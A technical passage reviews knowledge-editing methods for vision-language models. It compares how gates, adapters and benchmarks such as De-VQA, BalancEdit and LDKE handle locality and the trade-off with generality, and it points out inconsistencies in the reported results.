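Shi and colleagues installed new answers more reliably with the text and image adapters together than with either alone. The gain was small on questions, where reliability was 98.29 with both adapters, 97.79 with text alone and 95.89 with images alone. It was larger on captions, where BLIP-2's reliability was 96.86 with both, 82.61 with text alone and 94.00 with images alone, all with the gate. For new pictures of the same content, the scores were 96.27 with both, 80.49 with text alone and 93.19 with images alone.

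A plausible reason is that a caption describes the whole picture, while the prompt that asks for it is short and nearly the same every time. The text positions then hold little information specific to the edit, and changing the image positions gives the model more of it. For a short answer such as "Fort Smith", changing the text positions is nearly enough.

The joint version has two adapters and each single-side version has one, so the ablation does not separate the benefit of editing both sides from the benefit of a second adapter. Two adapters at text positions, or two at image positions, might close part of the gap with the joint version. On captions, the image adapter accounted for most of the gain over text alone, and adding the text adapter contributed less than 3 points of reliability.

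The caption results also contain some inconsistencies, so the question results are a firmer basis for judging the gate. Shi and colleagues write that the gate raised the average caption score from 81.77 to 97.97, but the five ungated scores in their table average 96.38, which makes the gain 1.59 points, not 16.20. In the same row, the ungated joint edit has a perfect text locality score, whereas the text adapter alone scored 99.35 even with the gate.

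### An easy test for a gate

MMEdit draws its unrelated image questions at random, so they usually differ from the edit in both picture and wording. A gate could in principle tell them from the edit by the wording alone. DualEdit's gate passes this test with a score of 99.89, but that is only weak evidence of how it handles inputs that closely resemble the edit.

If a user asks the edit's exact question about a photograph of Dallas, the shared wording alone could push the similarity above the threshold. Shi and colleagues report similarities only for the benchmark's own rephrasings, new pictures and unrelated questions, which include no such case.

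The medical results are a reason for caution about DualEdit's gate. BalancEdit's gate, which also compares internal states, failed to protect many correct answers when the edit's question came with another image. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* reports an average similarity of about 0.8 for medical models, which is also DualEdit's threshold for BLIP-2. If the last-position vectors were as similar to each other, a gate with that threshold would open for a large share of all questions, including unrelated ones.

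## Edited models that answer without using the image

The benchmark used to evaluate DualEdit never pairs the edit's exact question with a picture for which the correct answer is different. Han and colleagues built a test around such inputs, and most editing methods do badly on it. In their main example, an edit changes a model's answer about the color of a boy's shoes from "green" to "black". The edited model also answers "black" for a picture of yellow shoes. It gives the same answer when there is no picture, although the unedited model's reply in that case began with "Sorry".

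When a question resembles the edit, the edited model relies on the wording and neglects the image, a failure they call transient blindness. Despite the name, their experiments do not test whether the effect fades over time. It depends mainly on the question, because some of the same models still answer most unrelated image questions as they did before the edit.

### Four questions crossed with four images

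The test, De-VQA, creates a separate set of inputs for each edit. It takes four questions, each with its own image, and pairs every question with every image. The last question has no picture, so "no image" counts as the fourth image. For the shoe edit, the 16 combinations are:

| Question | Edited picture | Similar question's picture | Picture of a door | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit's question: the color of the shoes | Reliability | Similar | Mismatched | No image |
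| Similar question: the color of the hat | Similar | Similar | Not used | No image |
| Unrelated: the position of the door | Mismatched | Not used | Older image locality | Not used |
| Unrelated: Matthew Perry's role in *Friends* | Not used | Not used | Not used | Older text locality |

A retriever finds a similar question in the dataset by comparing wording. It skips any candidate whose answer is the same as the edit's new answer.

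Older benchmarks use only the two locality cells on the diagonal, where question and image are both unrelated to the edit. Han and colleagues add seven more cells in three groups. Random-image locality covers the mismatched inputs, no-image locality the inputs without a picture, and consistent-image locality the inputs with a similar question or image. If a is the edit's new answer, all three use the same formula:

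locality = E of 1{ answer of the edited model ≠ a }

A score of 100% means that the edited model never gave the new answer to these inputs.

### Results for existing editors

Han and colleagues made one edit at a time to BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, using MMEdit's questions and VLKEB. Their main results use one input type from each group rather than the group's average. The table shows these scores for BLIP-2 on MMEdit's questions, in percent. T-Patcher adds a few neurons to the last feed-forward layer for each edit, and LiveEdit selects among stored edits for each input.

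| Method | Reliability | Older image locality | Edit's question, no image | Edit's question, mismatched image | Similar question with its own image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language side | 100 | 19 | 22 | 5 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning, visual side | 67 | 34 | 100 | 33 | 73 |
| SERAC | 100 | 3 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| LiveEdit | 94 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| LTE | 100 | 88 | 29 | 32 | 61 |
| T-Patcher | 86 | 44 | 22 | 38 | 58 |
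| MEND | 100 | 96 | 4 | 7 | 59 |

The problem is clearest with MEND. It preserved 96% of the answers in the older image test, but when the edit's question was paired with an unrelated image, the model gave the new answer 93% of the time. SERAC's damage was already visible in the older test, where it scored 3.

Han and colleagues report that SERAC, LiveEdit and LEMoE all score below 30 without an image, below 10 with a mismatched image and below 20 on similar inputs. Their detailed results include one exception, in which SERAC scores 33 on VLKEB's similar inputs.

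LEMoE, which trains a separate small network for each edit, scores 0 on all three measures in every setting. Under the formula, a score of 0 means that the model gave the new answer to every neighboring input. This is hard to believe, because the model gave the new answer for only 24% to 43% of the edit cases themselves.

HICE, an editor that uses a classifier to decide whether to add the edit to the prompt, scores exactly 49.4 on all seven new input types with both models. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that HICE does not understand the combined input. The identical scores could also come from a fault in the evaluation.

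### What the scores count as failure

The formula accepts any answer except the new one, so De-VQA tests whether the new answer spreads to other inputs, not whether the model keeps its old answers.

This rule also favors editors that install few edits, because an editor that rarely produces the new answer will rarely produce it in the wrong place. On MiniGPT-4 with MMEdit's questions, T-Patcher had the highest average locality of the existing editors, at 58, but installed only 20% of the edits.

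The rule can also penalize correct answers. Suppose the edit's question is about shoes and its answer is "black", while the similar question is about a boy's yellow hat. The retriever accepts this pair because "yellow" differs from "black". De-VQA then combines the boy's picture with the question about shoes. If the boy is wearing black shoes, the correct answer, "black", counts as a failure.

Some similar inputs may be within the edit's scope. In the Wichita Falls case, the retriever could select "What city is featured in the image?" as a similar question from another case. When paired with the edited photograph, that question just rephrases the edit question, so the model should answer "Fort Smith". That answer would raise the model's Generality score but lower its De-VQA score. The problem is probably common on VLKEB, where many questions ask for the name of whatever the picture shows.

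The results also lack scores for an unedited model, so they do not show how many of the failures the edit caused. In one experiment, Han and colleagues used MEND to edit only the visual side, which they say leaves answers without an image unchanged. The scores without an image from this experiment should therefore match those of an unedited model and can be used as a substitute.

On MMEdit's questions, this substitute scores 98 to 100 without an image, while language-side MEND scores between 4 and 23, so almost all of those failures come from the edit. On VLKEB's similar question without an image, the substitute scores only 65 for BLIP-2 and 48 for MiniGPT-4, compared with 41 and 28 for language-side MEND. More than half of MEND's apparent failures on VLKEB would therefore have occurred without the edit. On the edit's own question without an image, MEND scores at least 99.5 on VLKEB with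 both models, so there is no sign there that the edited models answer without using the image.

The evaluation may also have used more than one scoring rule. For MEND on MMEdit's questions, the scores for five of the seven input types are multiples of 0.5 percentage points, as a sample of 200 edits would produce. The scores for the other two, the unrelated question with the edited picture and the similar question with its own picture, are not, and may use the older token-matching rule. If the sample was 200 edits, the standard error of a score is at most 3.5 points, which is too small to affect the main contrast between MEND's old and new scores.

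### Does the picture still influence the answer?

To find the cause, Han and colleagues traced which image and text positions contribute to the answer before and after an edit. The procedure works backward from the output:

1. It starts with the vector h at the last position in the top layer, where the model predicts the answer.
2. It separates h into the vector from the previous layer, the attention output a and the feed-forward output m.
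3. It gives the attention output a contribution score (below).
4. If the score reaches a threshold, it adds the positions that received the most attention to a list of important positions, then repeats the process for those positions.
5. In each layer, it divides the total score of the listed image positions by that of the listed text positions.

The contribution score, with p standing for each of the three parts of h, is:

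score(a) = ‖h − a‖ / Σₚ ‖h − p‖ + cos(h, a)

The cosine is higher when the attention output points in the same direction as h, which is a reasonable sign of influence. The first term is harder to justify because it is higher when the attention output is farther from h, and can therefore work against the cosine.

To check the method, they masked every position not on the list. Masking in the top four layers preserved 87% to 95% of the model's performance. With BLIP-2 on MMEdit's questions, masking from layer 25 upward preserved 56%, and masking in all layers preserved almost none.

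These figures only weakly support the list. Much of the relevant image content has probably reached the last position by the top layers, so masking most other positions in those layers might do little harm whichever ones the list contained. Masking the same number of randomly chosen positions would show whether the listed ones matter more.

In the unedited model, image positions contributed a large share in the layers above 29. MEND, which edits the last three language layers, reduced this share considerably. Below layer 20, the edited and unedited models were nearly the same.

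A second measurement compared how much the edit changed the final-layer output distributions at image and text positions. For BLIP-2 on similar inputs, the divergence at image positions was 2.5% of that at text positions. Han and colleagues conclude that MEND changes the text side too much relative to the image side, which makes the model depend on text.

This imbalance does not establish the cause of the failures. The answer comes from a text position, so an edit that produces a new answer has to change the output there. Final-layer outputs at image positions cannot affect the answer. An edit that pushed the output toward "black" for any question about shoes would cause the same failures, even if the model still processed the picture normally.

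Results from another benchmark suggest that edited models often still use the image. In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended VLKEB with questions that require the model to recognize a person and then recall a fact. For example, an edit makes a model call the person in a photograph of Joe Biden "Donald Trump", and the model must then say which university the person in the image attended. After MEND edits, LLaVA scored 92.1% on facts about the original person, compared with 92.2% before editing. The edited model apparently still recognized Biden and had only learned to give another name.

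They also asked LLaVA for the original person's full name in a text-only prompt. Its score for giving the new name rose from 26.1% before editing to 97.2% after MEND, but stayed at 26.1% after visual-side fine-tuning. The unedited score is surprisingly high for a wrong name, which may mean that the evaluation gives credit for individual tokens.

MiniGPT-4 appears in both these results and De-VQA. After MEND edits on VLKEB, it avoided the new answer when the edit's question came without a picture. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, however, the score for giving the new name was 94.2% when a text question named the original subject. MEND may connect the old name to the new one, which would explain both results. A question like "What city is shown?" contains neither name, so without a picture nothing would trigger the connection.

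Wu and colleagues count a text-only answer that gives the new name as an error because their edits are meant to change only how the model identifies an image. That reason would not apply to every edit. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) defines an edit as replacing the object of a fact while keeping its subject and relation, so a text question about the same subject could be in scope.

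### Protecting similar inputs during training

Han and colleagues tried to correct the failure by adding a locality loss to MEND:

L = 0.1 · L_edit + L_loc + L_new

L_edit rewards the new answer, and L_loc is MEND's existing penalty for changes on unrelated inputs with and without a picture. L_new penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models on three further inputs:

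- the edit's question with a mismatched image
- the edit's question without an image
- a similar question with its own image

The paper describes the loss as restoring the balance between image and text, but the formula doesn't include image positions or attention. The loss only adds near neighbours to the protected inputs. It is also stricter than the De-VQA score, because it trains the model to keep its original output, while De-VQA accepts anything except the new answer.

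The table gives the detailed scores in percent, averaged over both models and both datasets. It also includes the edits to the visual side and to both sides, which used MEND without the added loss.

| Input | Language side | Language side, added loss | Both sides | Visual side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text question (older test) | 99 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Unrelated image question (older test) | 85 | 75 | 86 | 53 |
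| Edit's question, mismatched image | 7 | 48 | 6 | 60 |
| Unrelated question, edited image | 74 | 70 | 75 | 23 |
| Edit's question, no image | 53 | 78 | 52 | 100 |
| Similar question, no image | 28 | 59 | 25 | 78 |
| Edit's question, similar image | 19 | 41 | 18 | 54 |
| Similar question, edited image | 10 | 46 | 9 | 15 |
| Similar question with its own image | 53 | 62 | 52 | 63 |
| Average | 48 | 64 | 47 | 61 |

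With the added loss, MEND's average over all nine inputs rises by about 17 percentage points, which matches the 17% improvement Han and colleagues report. Reliability falls by at most 3.5 points. The largest drop is on unrelated image questions, where the score falls from 85 to 75.

The headline scores use the same three types of input as the added loss, so some improvement is expected. The other four types are a better test of whether the protection generalizes. Scores on three of them rose by 22 to 36 points, while the score on the fourth, an unrelated question with the edited picture, fell slightly.

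Protecting one type of input can also help with others. On MiniGPT-4 with MMEdit's questions, protecting only the edit's question without an image raised the score for mismatched images from 3 to 61. But on BLIP-2, protecting the edit's question both without an image and with a mismatched one brought those scores to 100 and 98, while the similar question with the edited picture scored only 3. Han and colleagues prefer to protect all three types because the results are more stable.

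The paper's summary gives the new method's scores as about 70 without an image and on similar inputs, and 60 with a mismatched image. The 60 is probably too high. Six of the new method's scores are exactly 10, 20 or 30 points higher in the main results than in the detailed results, and one of MEND's scores differs by exactly 20 points between the two. These gaps suggest copying errors. In the detailed results, the new method scores near 50 with a mismatched image, which is still a large improvement on MEND's 7.

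The method also raised Qwen-VL's scores, from 20 to 50 for mismatched images and from 10 to 52 for similar inputs. The paper lists both gains as about 15 points, but its own scores give gains of 31 and 42.

### Language side, visual side or both

Han and colleagues conclude from the comparison of modules that editing the visual side or both sides greatly improves locality but lowers reliability and generality by more than 20%. They therefore recommend editing only the language model, with suitable losses. The detailed scores support the locality claim for edits to the visual side but not for edits to both sides. Editing both sides gave an average of 47, compared with 48 for the language side alone, and no input type changed by more than 3 points.

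Visual-side edits average 61, but they score only 23 when an unrelated question comes with the edited picture. A visual-side edit changes how the model represents the picture, so it can easily change the answers to other questions about it. These edits also preserve only 53% of answers in the older image test, though they do well when the edit's question comes with a different image or none.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* found a similar weakness on BLIP-2. On questions about the edited image whose answers should stay the same, visual-side fine-tuning scored 24 and language-side fine-tuning scored 36. VisEdit scored 48, so its soft gate protected these answers much less than it protected answers to random image questions.

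The loss of reliability also fits other results for visual-side MEND. In tests by Wu and colleagues on LLaVA, it installed 70.7% of the edits, compared with 99.0% for language-side MEND. It is less clear why a joint edit would lose reliability, since it can still change the language model. With DualEdit, by contrast, Shi and colleagues found that adapters on both sides installed slightly more edits than either alone. The editing method may explain the difference, since MEND has to learn how to alter gradients in both modules, while DualEdit adds trained adapters.

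These results weaken the case for joint editing as a remedy for transient blindness. Adding the visual side to MEND did not improve locality, while adding near neighbours to the protected inputs greatly improved it without changing the visual side. The results do not rule out that joint editing could help when combined with the same protection. Han and colleagues applied their loss to different modules of Qwen-VL, but report only the average over those modules.

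The depth of a language-side edit may matter as well. Wu and colleagues argue that early language layers connect the image to an entity and later layers recall facts about it. If so, an early edit should be better at changing what the model recognizes without connecting the old name to the new one. They tested this with MEND on LLaVA:

| Edited part | Reliability | Image locality | New name given for the old subject, no image |
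|---|---|---|---|
| Early language layers | 98.6 | 97.2 | 59.7 |
| Late language layers | 99.0 | 86.8 | 97.2 |
| Visual side | 70.7 | 48.1 | 26.1 |

On this model, moving the edit to earlier language layers improved image locality and reduced the confusion between names, with almost no loss of reliability. On MiniGPT-4, the same change lowered the confusion score from 94.2 to 42.9, but it also lowered reliability from 99.4 to 87.2 and image locality from 85.5 to 76.9. The visual-side MEND scores for MiniGPT-4 match those for visual-side fine-tuning on all eight measures, probably because of a copying error.

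### Later tests with changed images

*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, which does not cite De-VQA, also includes a test that pairs the edit's question with unrelated images. The test checks whether correct answers stay correct after editing, which avoids two of De-VQA's problems. After a series of edits to four medical models, the share that did ranged from 18% to 71%, depending on the model and editor. The failure therefore does not depend on De-VQA's scoring rule.

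An edited model can also use the image but rely on the wrong part of it. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with photographs of birds. The model had to classify each bird as a land bird or a water bird, and they made 500 sequential edits to correct its mistakes. They then tested it on other pictures of the same species, some with a different background. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

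| Method | Water bird, water background | Water bird, land background | Land bird, water background | Land bird, land background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 60.9 | 80.6 | 98.5 | 94.3 |
| LiveEdit | 84.3 | 84.9 | 67.7 | 96.2 |

With LiveEdit, land birds in front of water were the hardest group, as expected if the model used the background to identify the bird. After fine-tuning, by contrast, a water background made the model more likely to answer "land" for both kinds of bird. This may be because Wang and colleagues edited only cases that the model had got wrong. These may have included many land birds that it had mistaken for water birds because of the water behind them, and correcting a long series of such cases could teach the model to associate water with "land".

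Masking the background and keeping only the bird raised accuracy from 83.8% to 92.4% for LiveEdit and from 85.2% to 87.8% for fine-tuning. De-VQA would not detect errors caused by the background, because it replaces or removes the whole picture and never changes the background alone.

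## Deciding which inputs an edit applies to

An editor can leave every original weight intact and still have poor image locality, because it may apply the edit to the wrong inputs. SERAC, with its text-only classifier, is the clearest case. The gate is therefore a separate design choice from the weights that produce the new answer. If the original model answers whenever the gate is closed, the two combine as follows:

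image locality = 1 − q·c

Here q is the share of unrelated image questions for which the gate opens, and c is the share of those whose answer then changes. A gate that never opens wrongly gives perfect locality, however destructive the edit is. An editor without a gate has q = 1, so its locality depends only on c. Because c is at most 1, q is at least the share of all unrelated questions whose answers changed. An image locality of 24% therefore means that the gate opened for at least 76% of them.

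### What the gate takes as input

A new input can share its picture, its question, both, or neither with the Wichita Falls edit case.

| | Same question | Different question |
|---|---|---|
| Same picture | The edit case. The gate should open. | "Is it raining?" The gate should stay closed, but a gate that compares only pictures opens. |
| Different picture | A photograph of Dallas. The gate should stay closed, but a gate that compares only questions opens. | A photograph of a dog and a question about its breed. Either gate can stay closed. |

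A gate that uses a joint representation of picture and question can in principle separate all four cells. But two of the cells mix inputs inside the edit's scope with inputs outside it. A second photograph of Wichita Falls shares a cell with the photograph of Dallas, and "Which state is this?" shares one with "Is it raining?" To handle these cells correctly, the gate has to respond to what the picture shows and to whether the answer depends on the edited fact.

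HICE (Hierarchical In-Context Editing) compares only questions. Ma, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ComprehendEdit*, introduced it along with a benchmark of eight tasks, such as counting objects and reading text in pictures. Like IKE, it changes the prompt and not the weights:

1. A text encoder turns the question into a vector, and a random matrix expands the vector to 10,000 numbers. A linear classifier then predicts whether the question comes from the editing dataset or from outside it.
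2. HICE compares the question with a memory of outside questions that are hard to classify. If the closest match exceeds a threshold T, the gate stays closed.
3. If the question passes both checks, HICE puts the edit and 16 similar demonstrations before it. Otherwise the original model answers.

On MiniGPT-4 with MMEdit's questions, HICE had an image locality of 81.58. But its classifier learned to separate one dataset from others, rather than one edit from everything else. Ma and colleagues also tested questions from the edit's own dataset that the model had answered correctly before, choosing the nearest and farthest ones, first by picture and then by wording. After editing, the model still correctly answered only 8.80% of the questions chosen by picture and 46.34% of those chosen by wording. They acknowledge that using text alone has inherent limits here, since a question is often closely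 tied to its image.

### The threshold trade-off

Most gates open if the similarity between an input and the stored edit reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold is equivalent to using a wider radius around the edit. The invented similarities below show why this helps generality and hurts image locality.

| Input | Similarity to the edit | Should the gate open? |
|---|---|---|
| Edited photograph, rephrased question | 0.95 | Yes |
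| Second photograph of Wichita Falls, same question | 0.88 | Yes |
| Photograph of Dallas, same question | 0.84 | No |
| Second photograph of Wichita Falls, rephrased question | 0.80 | Yes |
| Edited photograph, "Is it raining?" | 0.72 | No |
| Wichita Falls at night, rephrased question | 0.66 | Yes |
| Photograph of Houston, rephrased question | 0.58 | No |
| Photograph of a dog, question about its breed | 0.20 | No |

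Suppose the model answers "Fort Smith" whenever the gate opens and gives its original answer otherwise. Generality is then the share of the four "yes" inputs that open the gate, and image locality is the share of the four "no" inputs that leave it closed.

| Threshold | Generality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.82 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 25 |

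No threshold scores 100 on both measures, because the photograph of Dallas is more similar to the edit than two of the in-scope inputs are. Only a representation that ranks the inputs' similarity to the edit differently could fix this. The scores also depend on which inputs are tested. If the dog were the only unrelated input, a threshold of 0.65 or 0.50 would score 100 on both measures.

HICE shows the same trade-off in practice, although its threshold, T, works in the opposite direction. T applies to the similarity with outside questions, so raising it makes the gate open more often. When Ma and colleagues raised T from 0.75 to 0.90, reliability rose from 85.33 to 95.70 and image locality fell from 93.62 to 57.82. The last step, from 0.85 to 0.90, raised reliability by less than one point and lowered image locality by 13 points.

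In one experiment, changing the representation worked better than adjusting T. Expanding the question vector to 15,000 numbers instead of 10,000 gave an image locality of 94.43 and a reliability of 92.59. Adjusting T gave a similar image locality, but with a reliability of only 85.33. The improvement may be partly luck, since the matrix is random and going from 5,000 to 10,000 numbers had made almost no difference.

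### A separate radius for each edit

A single threshold for all edits does not account for differences in their scope. In *BalancEdit*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of renaming a cat. A new name for one cat should apply only to that cat, while a new name for a breed should apply to every cat of that breed.

BalancEdit therefore stores a radius with each edit, in a codebook entry that also holds a key and a fine-tuned copy of one layer of the language model. The key is the average of the vectors that enter this layer when the model processes the edit case. If a new input falls within the radius of its nearest key, the model uses the fine-tuned copy in place of the original layer.

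To set the radius, BalancEdit creates two more inputs. The positive sample pairs the edited picture with a rephrased question, and the negative sample pairs the question with a completely black picture. With d as the distance from the key:

radius = α·d(positive) + (1 − α)·d(negative)

(The main text swaps α and 1 − α, but the appendix and the results fit this version.) If the distances were 2 and 10, an α of 0.2 would give a radius of 8.4. Guo and colleagues used 0.2 for MiniGPT-4.

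The method needs no training data beyond the edit itself, which is an advantage over MEND. However, a black picture is a poor substitute for a picture similar to the edited one. It shows how far the model's internal state moves when the picture has no content, whereas a photograph of Dallas has buildings and streets and may lie much closer to the edit. A radius that reaches most of the way to the black picture could easily include the Dallas photograph.

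The scores on OKEDIT, the benchmark that comes with BalancEdit, suggest that this happens often. To make its locality pictures, GPT-4 proposed a third possible answer to the edit's question, and an image generator drew a picture to match. These are the results for MiniGPT-4:

| α | Text generality | Image generality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (radius reaches the black picture) | 100.00 | 95.19 | 16.30 |
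| 0.2 | 99.87 | 76.46 | 53.14 |
| 1 (radius reaches only the rephrased question) | 45.94 | 24.22 | 100.00 |

At the narrowest radius, even text generality falls below 50, because many rephrasings lie farther from the key than the one used to set the radius. For the same model, BalancEdit's image locality was 71.74 on MMEdit's random image questions, well above the 53.14 here.

The paper's baseline for the unedited MiniGPT-4, an image generality of 72.21 on OKEDIT, is doubtful. If it were right, BalancEdit's 76.46 would hardly be an improvement. But at α = 1 the gate seldom opened, so BalancEdit should have scored close to the unedited model, and it scored only 24.22.

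Every new edit adds a region where the gate can open wrongly. After 50 successive edits to MiniGPT-4, image locality was 46.25, compared with 54.40 when each edit was made separately.

### Combining the picture and the question

LiveEdit checks the picture first and the question second. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts*, designed it for long series of edits. Each edit becomes an expert, a pair of small matrices that adjusts the vectors at one layer:

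1. For each edit, a trained generator produces the expert. A second trained component produces one vector for the question and one for the parts of the picture that matter to the question.
2. When a new input arrives, LiveEdit computes the same two kinds of vector for it.
3. It discards every expert whose picture vector matches the input less well than a learned reference does. The reference depends on the question, so there is no fixed threshold.
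4. It weights the remaining experts by how well their questions match and adds their adjustments to the layer's output.

If mₑ is the match between the input's question and the question of expert e, the weight is:

wₑ = σ(mₑ) · exp(mₑ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ)

The fraction divides the influence among the remaining experts. If only one expert remained, the fraction alone would give it a weight of 1, however poor the match. The factor σ(mₑ), which lies between 0 and 1, prevents this. At mₑ = −3, a lone expert gets a weight of about 0.05.

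After 1,000 edits to BLIP-2, LiveEdit had an image locality of 97.38 on MMEdit's questions and 100 on VLKEB, compared with 13.13 and 16.90 for SERAC. Both of LiveEdit's checks contributed to its scores. On MMEdit's questions, image locality fell to 75.66 when Chen and colleagues averaged the experts without weighting them by question, and to 84.77 when they summarized the whole picture instead of only the parts relevant to the question.

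These scores are hard to reconcile with the De-VQA results, where LiveEdit gave the new answer to nearly every mismatched picture. The two groups may have tested different versions of LiveEdit. For single edits to BLIP-2 on MMEdit's questions, Han and colleagues measured an image locality of 73 on the older test, while Chen and colleagues report 100.

A gate can also join the two kinds of information in a single vector. In *ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a user corrects an answer and explains the reasoning behind the correction. The editor stores these statements in a codebook and leaves the weights unchanged. For a new input, it retrieves the statements attached to the five nearest keys and puts them before the question. Each key combines a picture vector v with a question vector t, scaled by a weight w, so the squared distance between two inputs is:

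d² = ‖v − v′‖² + w²‖t − t′‖²

Qiu and colleagues describe two ways such a representation can be unbalanced. With vision bias, the same picture with a different question is closer to the edit than a similar picture with the same question. The gate then opens for "Is it raining?" before it opens for a second photograph of Wichita Falls. Raising w corrects this by moving "Is it raining?" farther from the edit while leaving the second photograph where it was. With language bias, a photograph of Dallas with the edit's question is closer to the edit than the edited photograph with a rephrased question, and lowering w helps.

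If the photograph of Dallas and the second photograph of Wichita Falls both come with the edit's exact question, the text term is zero for both. Only the picture vectors can then separate them, whatever the value of w.

ReasonEdit's radius depends on the edits already stored. The gate opens only if the distance to the nearest key is below the first percentile of the distances between keys. Locality stayed high at percentiles below 2.5 and fell at percentiles of 5 or more.

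In tests on four models, including two versions of Qwen3-VL, ReasonEdit preserved 85% to 95% of the answers that were correct before the edit. BalancEdit preserved 31% to 60%, so its weak locality is not limited to older models. These percentages are not comparable with those for freely written answers, because the models chose from fixed options, and a small shift in their probabilities seldom changes such a choice.

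### Edited and unedited objects in one picture

In the table, the case with the same picture and a different question has proved especially difficult. A picture may show several objects when the edit concerns only one of them. Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark FGVEdit for this case in *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models*, using 11,112 samples from VQAv2. The first question about each picture serves as the edit. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each of the other questions as dependent on the edit if changing the first answer would affect its answer, and as independent otherwise. The benchmark's main score, Specificity, is the average of the percentage of dependent questions answered correctly and the percentage of independent questions whose answers stay the same.

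MSCKE is SERAC with a different gate, which encodes the picture and the question with CLIP, picks out the parts of the picture that relate to the question, and compares the result with the stored edit. On the same pictures, SERAC's text-only gate classified most inputs as in scope. MSCKE's gate raised Specificity from 31.92 to 61.60 on BLIP-2 and from 37.85 to 57.20 on MiniGPT-4.

These gains look smaller next to an editor that does nothing, which keeps every independent answer and so has a Specificity of at least 50. SERAC was therefore worse than no edit, and MSCKE was at most 12 points better. Even without a gate, MEND had a higher Specificity than MSCKE, at 65.85 on BLIP-2, and it reached 68.38 with MSCKE's gate.

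*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, from May 2026, attributes such failures to two causes. **Causal misalignment** means that an edit changes layers other than those that produce the fact, so it corrects the tested answer but not the answers that depend on it. **Feature entanglement** means that the model represents the edited fact and unrelated content so similarly that changing one disturbs the other, and a gate cannot reliably separate them. The paper's editor, LDKE, has one component for each problem.

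The first component, fast localization, chooses the layers to edit. It takes the vector at the last position of the prompt, before and after each feed-forward block in the upper half of the model, and converts both versions into word probabilities. Layer l then gets the score:

c(l) = log P_after(new answer) − log P_before(new answer)

LDKE edits the layers with the highest scores, using an editor network like MEND's. Scoring the layers takes about 5 milliseconds on BLIP-2, compared with more than six minutes for causal tracing, the method behind ROME's choice of layer. The score is an indirect guide because it finds the layers that already favor "Fort Smith", which may not be the layers that produced "Wichita Falls". In a comparison of ways to choose layers, fast localization gave 76.25% correct answers to dependent questions, against 70.90% for the last three layers. It did not improve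 locality on independent questions, which was 19.66 with fast localization and 19.83 with the last three layers.

The second component, the disentanglement classifier, is the gate. A small trained network transforms the vector at the last position, and the gate opens if the cosine similarity with the edit is at least 0.5. The training examples include near neighbours. For an edit e, a related question g, a near neighbour n and a margin m, one of the loss terms is:

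max(0, s(e, n) − s(e, g) + m)

The term is zero only if the related question's similarity to the edit exceeds the near neighbour's by at least m. Another term pulls s(e, g) toward 1 and pushes s(e, n) down to 0 or below. The table shows average similarity to the edit on BLIP-2, with the model's own vectors and with the transformed ones.

| Input | Model's own vectors | Transformed vectors |
|---|---|---|
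| Rephrased question | 0.947 | 0.932 |
| Dependent question, same picture | 0.754 | 0.697 |
| Independent question, same picture | 0.677 | 0.300 |
| Unrelated text question | 0.173 | 0.067 |

LDKE changes the representation and not just the radius. With the model's own vectors, a threshold of 0.5 would apply the edit to a typical question of either kind about the edited picture. After the transformation, the threshold falls between the two averages, although individual questions can still fall on the wrong side.

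How well this works depends on the model. The next table gives the percentage of independent questions about the edited picture whose answers did not change.

| Model | MEND | MSCKE | LDKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 71.59 | 69.53 | 86.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.81 | 16.26 | 65.24 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 19.83 | 12.14 | 23.54 |

On InternVL3.5, LDKE's gate must have opened for at least 76% of the independent questions. Yet the same editor preserved 99.78% of that model's answers on VLKEB, where the picture changes as well as the question. A nearly perfect VLKEB score therefore does not show that a gate can separate two questions about the same picture.

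### Does a gate only hide the damage?

The main objection to gates is that they hide an edit from unrelated inputs without making the edited model itself sound. DualEdit, for example, owes its near-perfect image locality to its gate. The 19.66 for fast localization apparently comes from LDKE's edited weights without the gate, which means that those weights changed about four in five of the answers to independent questions. (The paper labels this comparison Gemma 3, but its figures for the last three layers are identical to MEND's on InternVL3.5.)

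Defenders of gates can reply that users see only the output of the whole system, which is what image locality measures. If the gate stays closed, the user gets the original answer, whatever the edited weights would have produced. Guo and colleagues also point out that when edits are stored separately, an operator can inspect an edit and remove it without affecting the rest of the model.

The reply is sound wherever the gate is right, but it does not cover every case. The gate must open for a question about the postcard of Wichita Falls and Dallas, and once open it cannot protect the name Dallas. The gate also cannot repair edits that interfere with each other. After 10 successive edits, LDKE's reliability fell almost to zero, while LiveEdit's scores stayed steady through 100 edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* attributes this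 drop to LDKE's editor network, which learned to edit the original weights and works less well as they change.

Gates also require extra time and memory. On BLIP-2, MSCKE's gate takes 36 milliseconds per input, compared with 121 milliseconds for the base model, and its counterfactual model takes up another 4.22 gigabytes. BalancEdit has to keep a fine-tuned copy of a layer for each entry in its codebook.

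Gates make mistakes, so it still helps to limit how many unrelated answers an edit changes when its gate wrongly opens. If a gate opens for 10% of unrelated image questions, an edit that changes 80% of the answers to those questions gives an image locality of 92, while one that changes only 20% gives 98.

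## What editing both modules together would require

Joint editing has so far done little for image locality. DualEdit's high score came from a gate, and extending MEND to the visual module changed almost nothing. A better reason to edit both modules is that some errors come from visual recognition and others from stored knowledge, and a correction may have to apply to questions with and without a picture. To do this safely, an editor would have to identify the kind of error, keep text and image answers consistent, preserve unrelated answers for both kinds of input, and keep working after many edits.

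### Find out what is wrong

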